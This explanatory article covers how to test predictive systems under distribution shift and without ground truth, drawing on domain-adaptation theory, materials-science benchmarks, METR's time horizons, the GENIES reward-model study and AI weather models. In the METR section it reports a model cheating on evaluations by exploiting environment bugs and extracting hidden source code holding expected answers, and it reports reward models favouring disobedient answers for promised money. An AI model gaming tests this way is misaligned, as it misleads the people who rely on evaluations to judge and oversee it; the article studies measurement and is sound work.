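# How to test a system in conditions where no reliable test data exist

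## When a system must be tested beyond its reliable data

Testing a predictive system means comparing its outputs with what turns out to be true. Developers compare a spam filter's verdicts with what recipients wanted to read, and forecasters compare a weather model's output with the weather that followed. Both tests need a record of correct answers, but such records cover only some of the conditions in which people use the systems. Forecasters may need a prediction for a storm stronger than any on record. A robot may encounter an object unlike anything in its training, and a developer has to judge a language model before the public has used it. Several fields have developed ways to test systems in such conditions, and all of these methods start from the ordinary test and the point where it stops working.

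### How an ordinary test works

A tester scores a system's output by comparing it with the ground truth, which is the correct answer or real outcome. A label is the ground truth recorded for one example, such as the "spam" mark a recipient gave a message. Labels can be wrong, for instance when someone misclicks, but in an ordinary test the tester treats them as correct.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 labelled messages. She sets aside 1,000 at random, trains the filter on the other 9,000, and then tests it on the 1,000. She holds these back because a filter could score perfectly on its training messages by memorising them. If the filter gets 950 of the 1,000 right, she estimates its accuracy at 95%. The standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points, so the filter's accuracy on messages of this kind is probably within 1.5 percentage points of 95%.

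That margin covers only the chance involved in which thousand messages were held back. The estimate also assumes that later messages will come from the same source, in the same mix. Formally, the assumption is that training and test examples are drawn independently from one fixed probability distribution. Shai Ben-David (2012) notes in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* that most guarantees in statistical learning depend on this assumption, and calls it unrealistic for many applications. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that the held-back estimate is no longer valid once the conditions change. A larger held-back set does not help, since it only gives a more precise figure for the old conditions.

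### Kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which people use it. For example, moving a spam filter from one person's mailbox to another's produces a distribution shift. Inputs are in-distribution if they come from the same range and mix of conditions as the training data, as new mail in the original mailbox probably does. They are out-of-distribution if they come from conditions the training data do not represent, such as a message in Finnish for a filter trained only on English.

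In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and correct answer does not. Suppose developers train a program on newspapers to tag each word as a noun, verb and so on, and a publisher then runs it on cookery books. The vocabulary changes, but "knife" in "the knife" is still a noun. In a concept shift, the correct answer for the same input changes. For example, the same shop newsletter is spam to someone who never signed up for it but not to a customer who did.

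A tester can rarely tell from the inputs alone which kind of shift she faces. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the type of shift as generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data. When the new inputs do not overlap with the training inputs at all, as with a storm beyond the historical record, the distinction itself becomes unclear, because there is no earlier answer for the same input that could have changed. According to *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), the existing measure of concept shift is ill-defined in that situation.

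### Why the ground truth is missing

Sometimes labels can be obtained, but they come late or cost too much. In *Conformal Calibration Transfer*, Doula (2026) considers a system calibrated on an old sensor that must now run on upgraded hardware. Engineers can easily run both sensors side by side and collect paired readings. Labelling the new readings is harder if it requires expert annotators, or if the system has to go into service before they can finish.

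In other cases, the data don't exist because the event has not happened. Nobody can score a forecast against observations of a storm more intense than any on record, however large the budget. Testers can only use milder storms or a model of the atmosphere.

A real test may also do harm. Engineers could collect real data on whether a car brakes for a child running out between parked vehicles, but they rightly refuse to put a child at risk and can stage the scene with a dummy instead.

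Finally, there may be no one who can judge the answer, even when it is complete and checking it doesn't depend on future events. For example, a language model might produce a proof of several hundred pages in a field so narrow that no available mathematician can follow every step.

These causes call for different responses. A tester limited only by cost can buy a few labels, and even a few help a great deal. With the other three causes, the tester can't buy labels for the cases that matter most. These causes can also overlap. For an unreleased language model, the real use has not happened yet, some of the informative tests would be dangerous, and some of the answers are too difficult for the graders to judge.

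### Two worlds with the same inputs

Without ground truth, a method cannot establish how well a system works on new inputs just by examining those inputs and the system's responses. It must also make some further assumption, as a small example shows.

A classifier sorts 1,000 new, unlabeled inputs into two classes. In world A, it is right on 800 of them, an accuracy of 80%. World B has the same inputs, but every correct answer is reversed. The classifier gives the same outputs there, so it is right on only the other 200, an accuracy of 20%.

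The inputs, outputs and confidence scores are the same in both worlds, so any method that uses only the inputs must return the same estimate in both. An estimate of 80% or 20% is exactly right in one world and 60 points off in the other. An estimate of 50% is 30 points off in both, which is the smallest worst-case error any single estimate can have.

A few labels can distinguish the two worlds. If the tester draws 20 of the inputs at random and finds their correct answers, she should see about 16 successes in world A and about 4 in world B. The chance of seeing 10 or more successes in world B is below one in 300. Without labels, she needs some other reason to rule out world B.

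Old labelled data can show which answers are correct in the new conditions only if something connects the old answers to the new ones. Garg and colleagues consider a tester who knows everything about the old conditions, including the labels, and exactly how the new inputs are distributed. They show that even she can identify an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the new conditions if and only if her assumptions leave exactly one possible relation between inputs and correct answers there.

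To prove this, suppose two relations remain possible and disagree on some inputs. Then there is a classifier that, on each of those inputs, gives an answer that is less likely under the first relation than under the second. Its error rate is strictly higher if the first relation holds, but everything the tester can observe is the same in both cases. The result concerns arbitrary classifiers, so a particular one may still happen to have the same error rate under both relations.

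It follows that no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two overlapping bell curves; a spam filter with round numbers has the same structure. Of 1,000 old messages, 500 are spam and 500 are wanted. Half of the spam contains a link, and none of the wanted mail does. The filter marks a message as spam exactly when it contains a link, so it misses 250 spam messages and is right 75% of the time. Now 1,000 new messages arrive, and 400 of them contain a link. Two explanations fit:

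| | Covariate shift | Label shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What stays fixed | How likely a message with (or without) a link is to be spam | How often spam (or wanted mail) contains a link |
| Spam among the new messages | 600 | 800 |
| Spam the filter misses | 200 | 400 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |

Label shift means that the proportions of the correct answers change while the examples within each class look as they did before. The old labels and the new inputs are the same in both columns, and the filter has either improved by 5 points or lost 15. (The paper claims that the two figures differ for every classifier. That is slightly too strong, because a sign is wrong in the last step of the proof. If 80% of the old spam and 20% of the old wanted mail had contained a link, the filter would be right 80% of the time on either explanation.)

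### What an assumption has to do

Some older results concern training rather than testing. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) asked when a learner with labelled examples from the old conditions and unlabelled inputs from the new ones can be sure of finding a good classifier. The two problems are closely related because someone who could work out the accuracy of every classifier in the new conditions could pick the best.

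Their most useful finding for a tester is that the covariate shift assumption guarantees little by itself. In a simple example, points are spaced evenly along a line. The training data contain only the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the new inputs are the even-numbered points. The correct labels for the even points could be all 1 or all 0. Both possibilities fit the training data, and both satisfy covariate shift, because no point occurs in both sets and so no label has changed. Any classifier's error rates on the even points under the two possibilities add up to 1, so under one of them it is wrong at least half the time, however much data of the same sort it is trained on.

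Most people will expect the even points to be 0, like their neighbours, which is reasonable but requires the extra assumption that nearby inputs usually share an answer. In a version Ben-David describes, the boundaries between classes run through regions where few inputs fall. Combined with covariate shift and enough training data wherever the new inputs are common, this assumption yields a guarantee, even for the simple rule of copying the label of the nearest training example.

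He also sets out a bound that separates what a tester can measure from what she cannot. For a classifier from a given family, the error in the new conditions is at most the error in the old conditions plus two terms:

new error ≤ old error + A + λ

The term A measures how much the input distributions differ between the old and new conditions, and a tester can estimate it from unlabelled samples. λ is the smallest sum of old and new errors that any single classifier in the family can achieve. Measuring λ requires labels from the new conditions, which are missing. The tester can show that the inputs look similar, but she has to argue for a small λ on other grounds.

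Correcting for shift under a wrong assumption can be worse than not correcting at all. A common remedy for shift is reweighting, which counts the old labelled examples more heavily where they resemble the new inputs. Ben-David and colleagues tested it with a pair of cases in which the learner has the same data. With numbers filled in, the training inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the label is 1 up to 0.7, then 0 up to 0.9, then 1 again. The learner can choose only a single cut, answering 1 below it and 0 above. Ordinary training puts the cut at 0.7 and gets the last tenth wrong. The new inputs all fall above 0.9, so reweighting makes only the last tenth count, and the learner switches to answering 1 there. This cuts the error on new inputs from 100% to zero if the labels in that region are still 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if a concept shift has turned them to 0.

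Recent work on statistical guarantees finds the same limit. Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible answers that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, say 90%. Doula proves that without labels from the new conditions or any assumption about those conditions, guaranteeing this rate requires sets that, in the worst case, contain on average at least 90% of all possible answers. For an image task with 100 classes, that is an average of at least 90 classes per image, which is no better than listing 90 classes at random without looking at the image. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) contains a similar impossibility result for guarantees that must hold for each class separately, again by comparing two possible worlds with the same inputs and the same labels from the old conditions.

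These are all worst-case results. Worlds in which every answer flips are rare, and Ben-David and colleagues say that carrying learning over to new conditions clearly works in practice. But the tester cannot get a guarantee from the inputs alone and has to bring in knowledge from elsewhere, such as the physics of the storm or experience with earlier shifts. Ben-David and colleagues say that an expert in the field should be able to judge whether an assumption holds, and that the assumption should be mathematically precise and strong enough to support a guarantee. Their impression in 2010 was that very few of the assumptions then in use met all three criteria.

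### The order of work

1. Find the boundary. The tester works out where the reliable labelled data end and in what respects the new conditions differ. Inside the boundary the ordinary test still holds, and it is cheaper than anything that replaces it.
2. Choose a substitute for the ground truth, and write down the assumption that comes with it. The substitute may be a part of the known range kept out of training, an accuracy estimate from unlabelled inputs, a simulator, or a partial check on answers that nobody can fully grade.
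3. Run the test, including in conditions chosen because they are severe or likely to cause failure.
4. Test the test. The tester applies the same procedure somewhere that ground truth does exist and compares its verdict with what really happened. This is validation: showing that a test predicts reality well enough for a stated use. A procedure that predicted accuracy well across five known shifts has earned some trust for a sixth of the same kind, and how much it has earned for a different kind depends again on an assumption.

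## Finding where the data end and holding out a comparable shift

Before choosing a substitute for the ground truth, a tester needs to know which of the new cases her labelled data already cover. She can't reliably judge this by intuition, because strange-looking cases can be easy to predict from old ones and ordinary-looking cases can have no counterpart in the data.

### Rare cases and uncovered cases

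Suppose an engineer has a program that predicts how far a car will travel before it stops, and 10,000 recorded stops to test it on. The stops began at speeds from 20 to 100 km/h, but only 12 began between 70 and 72. If the program predicts all 12 to within a metre, she can be 95% confident that it is off by more than a metre in at most about 22% of such stops. She can strengthen this weak result by recording more stops at that speed. The many stops at slightly lower and higher speeds also give her some reason to expect similar accuracy there. But she has no stops from 130 km/h, and recording more from below 100 will not help her test the program at that speed.

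The engineer has data on only a few stops from 71 km/h, so her problem at that speed is ordinary sampling error. Her data don't cover stops from 130 km/h at all, so she faces the problem of the two worlds with the same inputs and needs an assumption, such as a law of physics that holds at both speeds.

Checking the range of each feature separately will not show where the data end. Suppose the records include dry roads at every speed up to 100 km/h but wet roads only up to 50 km/h. They then include stops from 90 km/h and stops on wet roads, but no stops from 90 km/h on wet roads. With more features, such gaps become unavoidable. Twenty yes-or-no features have about a million possible combinations, so 10,000 records can cover at most 1% of them.

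Most of these gaps are harmless. If none of the recorded cars was orange, the program can still predict how an orange car will brake, because colour doesn't affect braking. It can interpolate, which means predicting the new case from recorded cases that surround it in speed, weight and tyre wear. The boundary of the data therefore depends on which features affect braking, so the engineer has to know something about brakes to locate it.

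There are two common ways to put a number on coverage. A distance measure takes the gap between the new case and the nearest training cases. The tester must first put the features on a common scale, usually by dividing each by its spread, because one km/h and one millimetre of tyre tread are not comparable. A density measure also counts how many training cases lie nearby. In kernel density estimation, she centres a small bell curve K on each of the n training cases x₁, …, xₙ and averages their heights at the new case x:

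density(x) = (1/n) × Σ K(x − xᵢ)

A case far from all the training data gets a density close to zero. But a rare case in the middle of the range can also get a low density, so the tester should check whether training cases lie on every side of it. If several models trained on the same data disagree about a case, that may also be a sign that it lies outside the data.

### When a strange test is only interpolation

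Researchers often choose a test because it appears to go far beyond the training data. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) checked how often such tests in materials science actually do. They used three databases of materials whose properties other researchers had calculated from quantum mechanics. In each of more than 700 tasks, they removed one group of materials from training and tested on that group. A group might be every material containing magnesium, every material with an element from one row of the periodic table, or every crystal with a certain symmetry. The models had to predict formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements.

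The score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the test group's average, and negative for anything worse. In one database, ALIGNN, a neural network that represents a crystal as a graph of atoms and bonds, scored above 0.95 on 85% of the tasks that left out an element. XGBoost, a much simpler method built from decision trees, did so on 68%. The training data contained no examples of the missing element bonded to anything. The models failed badly on only a few elements, mainly hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

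To explain this, Li and colleagues separate two meanings of "out-of-distribution". A test set is statistically out-of-distribution if some attribute, such as the elements present, has a different distribution from the training data. It is representationally out-of-distribution if its cases lie outside the region that the training data occupy in the space of all the features. They projected the features onto two dimensions, computed the density of training data at each test case, and counted a case as inside the region if the density exceeded 0.001.

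| Materials left out of training | Share inside the training region | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Those with five or more elements | 92% | Error lower than on an ordinary held-back set |
| Those with an element from the fifth row of the periodic table | 93% | R² of at least 0.95 for ALIGNN |
| Those with magnesium | 76% | Much lower R² on the 24% outside |
| Those with oxygen | 13% | R² above 0.9 inside, near 0 outside |
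| Those with hydrogen | 13% | R² of 0.8 inside |

Earlier researchers had presented success on materials with five or more elements as an emergent ability of large models. According to Li and colleagues, the models were interpolating, since the training data surround nearly all of these materials. Holding out crystals by symmetry made for an even easier test. A slight distortion turns a cubic crystal into one of a different class, so even after the researchers removed every cubic crystal, near-copies remained in the training set.

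Where the data end also depends on the system, so the same held-out set can require interpolation from one system and extrapolation from another. ALIGNN describes an element by attributes such as its electronegativity and its place in the periodic table, so a missing element sits between its neighbours. LLM-Prop, a language model in the same study, reads each element's name as a separate piece of text. It predicted well in the ordinary test but came last on most of the tasks with a missing element.

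Collecting more data from inside the region may not help outside it. When the training set grew from 10,000 to a million hydrogen-free materials, the error on hydrogen compounds grew fivefold. ALIGNN also systematically overestimated the energies of hydrogen compounds, but its predictions still had a correlation of 0.7 with the true values. Someone could use such a model to rank compounds roughly, but not to predict their energies.

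The density measure tracks error on average, with many exceptions. Li and colleagues could check their threshold only because they had labels for the left-out materials. A tester without labels for the new conditions has to set the threshold on labeled groups and assume that it also applies to the new conditions.

### A measuring instrument at its limit

A system can also improve beyond the range that a test can measure. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, has documented this with its "time horizons". *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which uses a suite of over a hundred tasks, mostly in software. Skilled people attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer.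 The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

This works well if the suite contains plenty of tasks on both sides of the crossing. But most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Suppose a model completes 75% of eight-hour tasks (odds of 3 to 1) and the suite has few longer tasks. The curve crosses 50% at 24 hours if the odds halve each time the task length doubles, at about 68 hours if they fall by only 30% per doubling, and at about 14 hours if they fall by three quarters. The suite would need more long tasks to show which of these slopes is right.

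METR's own estimates have the same problem. In March 2026, after correcting a mistake in its calculations, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, says she does not take the 12 hours literally. The suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and the time a human would need is more often a guess for the long ones. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

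Near the limit, small decisions about scoring can also change the answer greatly. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon under three ways of treating these attempts:

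| Cheating attempts count as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| No data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and 11,400 hours is over five years of full-time work. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several long tasks, which were the informative ones for such a capable model. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

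The obvious fix is to add longer tasks, as METR did in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the update, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, the new tasks include some that are much longer and some that are more open-ended. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored them and found none useful. A task like this extends the range of the test but relies on human opinion instead of an automatic check.

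Later the same month, the forum author ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount does not change their growth rate. An error that grows with task length would change it. METR might, for instance, have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data.

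### Choosing what to hold out

Once the tester knows where the data end, she can draw a second boundary inside them. She trains the system on the data on one side and tests it on the labeled data on the other, called the held-out shift. She then uses the result as a proxy for how the system will perform beyond the real boundary.

A split by site holds out whole hospitals, cameras or factories for testing. The tester has to decide what counts as a site. If a hospital bought a new scanner halfway through the record, the scanner may matter more than the building. All the images of one patient should also stay on the same side of the split, or the system may score well by recognising patients. A thousand images from one held-out hospital give a precise estimate of performance there, but only one observation of how performance changes when the system moves to a new hospital.

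With a split by time, the tester trains the system on data from before a cut-off date and tests it on data from after. She usually needs to leave a gap after the cut-off, because events just after it may be nearly identical to events just before. The gap should match the real delay between training and use. If a bank will use a fraud detector for a year between updates, a test on the week after the cut-off will overstate how well it performs over that year. One cut-off gives only one sample of change, so it's worth repeating the test with several cut-off dates.

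A split by severity keeps the most extreme events out of the training data, as researchers do when they train weather models without the strongest storms. Holding out the largest 1% of a river's floods may leave too few to score, but if the tester holds out the largest 20%, most of the test floods will be moderate. She must also remove each flood in full, because removing only the peak leaves the hours of rising water before it in the training data.

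Splits by difficulty need a definition of "difficult" that does not depend on the system being tested. If the tester calls a question hard because the system gets it wrong, she has fixed the result in advance. METR's human completion times avoid this, as do school grades or the length of a problem. Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, trained neural networks to translate simple commands into sequences of actions. With a random split, the best network was right more than 99% of the time. When they trained on short sequences and tested on longer ones, the best network was right about 20% of the time.

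All of these splits test a way of building the system, but perhaps not the system that will be used. Before release, a developer will usually want to retrain on all the data, including the extreme floods, which leaves no held-out floods for scoring the final model.

### What the benchmarks of 2020 and 2021 found

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, one of two collections of held-out shifts that shaped how machine-learning researchers run such tests. DomainBed contains seven sets of images, each divided into "domains". In one set, the domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Researchers train a model on all but one domain, test it on the missing one, and repeat this for each domain.

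Many research groups had proposed training methods meant to cope with new domains, and each had reported an improvement. But they had tuned their methods to different degrees and chosen their final models by different rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared about a dozen of these methods with ordinary training, which minimises the average error on all the training data pooled together. They gave every method the same networks and the same tuning budget. None of the specialised methods beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average.

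Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) built WILDS from shifts that occur in practice, such as wildlife photographs from new camera traps and satellite images from later years. In one of its ten original datasets, the task is to detect tumours in patches of tissue from five hospitals. A model trained in the ordinary way on three of the hospitals was right on 93% of new patches from those three, 85% from a fourth hospital and only 70% from the fifth. The three specialised methods the researchers tried did worse than ordinary training at the fifth hospital.

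A tester who had held out only the fourth hospital would have expected a loss of about 8 points at the next new site, but would have seen a loss of 23. Holding out more sites would have given her some idea of how much the loss varied between sites.

### Choosing a model without target data

DomainBed also exposed a problem with choosing a model that ordinary tests don't reveal. Training one method with different settings, or stopping it at different times, produces dozens of candidate models. In an ordinary test, the tester picks the one that scores best on held-back data. If conditions are going to change, that score was measured under different conditions from those the model will face.

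Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules for choosing a model. A developer can pick the model that does best on held-back data from the training domains, on the assumption that it will also do best elsewhere. She can leave out each training domain in turn and pick the settings that do best on the domains left out, although this requires several domains and trains each model on less data. Or she can pick the model that scores best in the target domain, which is impossible when the target has no labels. Published results based on this last rule show what a method could achieve with labels that its users will not have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method for handling new domains is incomplete without a rule for choosing the model.

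Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes more recent research, by Olawale Salaudeen, Sanmi Koyejo and colleagues, on whether benchmarks favor the right models. They studied "accuracy on the line", the pattern in which models with higher accuracy in the old conditions also have higher accuracy in the new ones. Where this pattern holds, a model can be chosen by its accuracy in the old conditions. The pattern fails when a model relies on a spurious correlation, a relation in the training data that does not hold elsewhere. In one set of lung X-rays, many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment, so a model could score well by detecting the tube.

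Suppose model A relies on tubes and is right on 95% of X-rays at the training hospital, while model B uses the appearance of the lung and is right on 90%. On untreated patients, A's accuracy falls to 60% and B's is 88%. A developer who compares the models on the training hospital's data would choose A. Holding out a second hospital would lead to the same choice if its doctors also X-ray patients after inserting the tube. The developer would choose B only if the held-out set had no link between tube and disease.

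Salaudeen and colleagues call a benchmark misspecified if a model that uses every correlation in the training data still does well on the shifted data. They found accuracy on the line in many of the image datasets of DomainBed and WILDS, and concluded that these datasets cannot show whether a model resists spurious correlations. Ordinary training may therefore have matched the specialised methods on DomainBed partly because the tests contained little of the problem those methods address. The researchers advise choosing benchmarks that do not show accuracy on the line, and examining datasets individually, because an average can hide the few that matter.

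So whether a developer can choose a model by its ordinary test score depends on the shift. In the materials study, models that did best in the ordinary test also tended to do best on new crystal symmetries. But on the hardest left-out elements (hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen), the random forest, a simple model, came first or second despite having one of the weakest ordinary test scores.

Even a well-chosen held-out shift becomes a less reliable test the more it is used to compare models. If a developer compares 20 equally good models on it, and chance moves each score by about 2 points, the highest-scoring model will appear nearly 4 points better than it is. She therefore needs one shift for choosing the model and another, which she has not looked at, for reporting its accuracy.

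### Arguing that the held-out shift resembles the real one

A score on a held-out shift is useful only if the real shift causes failures in a similar way, and the tester has to argue that it does. In the X-ray example, the model fails when the timing of the tube changes. The second hospital differs from the first in many ways, but not in that timing. A hospital with almost identical equipment and patients would be a better test if its doctors took the X-rays before treatment.

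METR's suite shows how much test results can differ from real use, even at task lengths the suite covers well. METR warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, with clear success criteria and little need for background knowledge. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents inside the company completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam compares the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time. He finds that the lengths projected on METR's scale are 33 times as long as those for real work at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. The projections come from a separate index of capability, and METR did not measure them directly. Some of the gap arises because the people whose times METR used were new to the tasks, and someone familiar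 with the work would be faster. Naam puts that effect at a factor of 10 at most.

The argument is hardest to make when people cannot judge the real cases at all. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, by Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), examines such a case. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. In this study the reward model had to pick which of two responses follows an instruction better. Developers can train it on instructions whose responses people can grade, such as a request for a healthy grocery list. They also want it to judge well on instructions whose responses nobody can grade, such as a request for major advances in AI safety research, but they cannot test that directly.

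They propose testing many loosely similar shifts where people can grade the answers on both sides. They compare this to testing aircraft parts in wind tunnels before a flight. If the good judgement a training method produces carries over from easy questions to hard ones, and from one subject to another, it is more likely to carry over to questions whose answers people can't judge.

Clymer and colleagues built 69 such shifts. In some, the test data simply differ greatly from the training data. For example, a reward model is trained on programming problems and then tested on answers about US history, or trained on easy puzzles and then tested on hard ones. The researchers defined a task's difficulty by how many English speakers could evaluate it. Other shifts test for a suspected fault. In one, the prompt offers the responder $100 for disobeying the instruction, and the reward model should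 still score the obedient answer higher.

The reward models did well on the large shifts but much worse on the probing shifts. LLaMA-30B, a language model from Meta, trained only on Python problems and reached 84% accuracy on US history, where guessing would give 50%. On the probing shifts, the same kind of reward model often preferred plainly disobedient answers when the prompt offered money for them, and it favoured responses that repeated common human errors. If the researchers had run only the large shifts, they could have concluded that the model had learned to recognise whether a response follows an instruction.

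The reward model seems to have learned something closer to a preference for text that resembles the internet. The researchers compared it with a crude rule of picking whichever response was more predictable to the original language model. The reward model made the same choice as this rule on 70% of the test examples but was right on only 66%. Larger models did better on the large shifts but, on average, no better on the probing ones. Across the 69 shifts, results from a model with 13 billion parameters closely predicted those from the 30-billion one (a correlation of 0.95). That would let developers try out methods on small models, though nobody has shown that it holds across larger gaps in size.

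The GENIES benchmark consists of 15 of the shifts, selected to be varied and hard for standard fine-tuning. It scores a training method by

(S − Z) / T

where S is the accuracy on the new questions after training on the old ones, Z is the accuracy of the crude rule, and T is an estimate of what the model can do when it trains on the new kind of question directly. With S = 70%, Z = 55% and T = 90%, the score is 17%. A method that always reached T would score about 48% on these shifts. The best of the seven methods, which finds a direction in the model's internal activity that separates good responses from bad ones, scored 12%. Standard fine-tuning scored 4%, although it had the highest accuracy in the ordinary test, at 94% against 86%.

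The comparison is somewhat unfair to standard fine-tuning, because the researchers had picked shifts on which it failed. The two methods tied at 7% over all the large shifts, and their results were 14% and 9% over all the probing shifts. Even the better method was at most barely better than chance on 6 of the 15.

Clymer and colleagues raise the main objection to GENIES themselves. People can do every one of its tasks, so a language model can do well on them by imitating human judgement. When the questions go from easy to hard, the model may switch from imitating an average person to imitating an expert. It has no one to imitate on a question beyond any expert, so a method that worked on all 69 shifts could fail there for a reason that is absent from all of them. Adding more easy-to-hard shifts of the same sort would not answer this objection.

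The benchmark also measures average accuracy. If developers use the reward model to train another model, that model may learn to exploit any remaining errors, so the reward model would have to be accurate in the worst case too.

Clymer and colleagues suggest testing on tasks at which language models already outperform people, such as predicting the next word of a text. People are poor at this, but the text contains the correct answer, so a tester can score judgements that no person could make reliably.

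## AI weather models tested on extremes they never saw

In weather forecasting, researchers can check held-out tests of this kind because they learn the true outcome within days. They can also test on decades of past weather without waiting for the next storm.

A physics-based weather model solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move. A learned model is a neural network that takes the current state of the atmosphere and outputs the state six or twelve hours later. To forecast further ahead, users feed each output back in. Developers usually train these networks on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Learned models now match or beat the best physics-based ones on ordinary weather, and run thousands of times faster. However, they have been fitted only to weather within the historical record, while the equations of motion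 also hold for weather more extreme than any on record.

### Removing the strongest storms

A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created artificial gray swans by removing strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model that takes relatively little compute to train.

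Lower pressure at a cyclone's centre means a stronger storm. The researchers removed every moment from the 1979 to 2015 ERA5 data when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly the cyclones in Categories 3 to 5 on the five-step hurricane scale. To check whether having less training data was itself harmful, they also trained a control version with a quarter of the data removed at random but all the strong storms kept. They trained each version five times from different random starting weights and tested it on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

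The control version and the one trained on all the data forecast these storms fairly well, though both made them somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong storms intensified them for about a day, until the pressure neared 988 hPa. Intensification then slowed sharply, and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. If the pressure had already fallen below 988 hPa when the forecast began, this version weakened the storm. For Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 140 km/h in a day in 2023, all 255 forecasts from this version stayed above 980 hPa for five days. A forecaster relying on them would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm, with no warning that it could grow stronger.

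Ordinary tests did not reveal this weakness. All three versions scored about the same on global weather and on weaker cyclones. The version trained without strong storms also predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well as the full version, because a cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare.

The researchers also trained versions without the strong storms from just one ocean basin, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. In the basin whose strong storms were left out, both did much better than the version trained without any strong tropical storms. They forecast intensification for every storm tested there, and many of their forecasts had pressures well below 970 hPa. On 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the version trained without that basin's strong storms did about as well as the version trained on the full data.

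Every version had also trained on storms outside the tropics with pressures as low as those of the test storms, but these did not help. Such storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat released when water vapour condenses, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two. A tester who checked only the range of pressures in the training data would have found the Category 5 storms within it.

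Sun and colleagues tested only one model, though they expect other learned models to fail in the same way because they learn in the same way. Their test storms were also much stronger than those in training, at Category 5 compared with a maximum of Category 2 for the tropical cyclones in training. A future storm that breaks the real record would probably exceed it by a smaller margin.

### Dubai's rainfall in 2024

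In April 2024, a storm dropped an average of 60 mm of rain in 12 hours on a 100-kilometre square around Dubai. The highest value for that area in the training data was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examined how three learned models had forecast the storm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS predicted peaks of more than 50 mm, while FuXi predicted about 25 mm.

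A model could forecast such an event by extrapolating from weaker storms in the same place, or by learning from storms of similar or greater strength elsewhere, which the researchers call translocation. Dubai's rain came from an extratropical cyclone, and the training data contained many such cyclones in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more. The researchers therefore call the event a regional gray swan. A global gray swan would be stronger than any similar event anywhere in the data.

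To see which explanation was right, the researchers trained GraphCast further on data that capped rain from similar storms at 30 mm per 12 hours everywhere except around Dubai. The local data did not change, so a model that extrapolated from local storms should have forecast the Dubai storm as well as before. Instead, GraphCast's rain forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm, although the model still predicted the winds and pressure patterns correctly and its global scores hardly changed.

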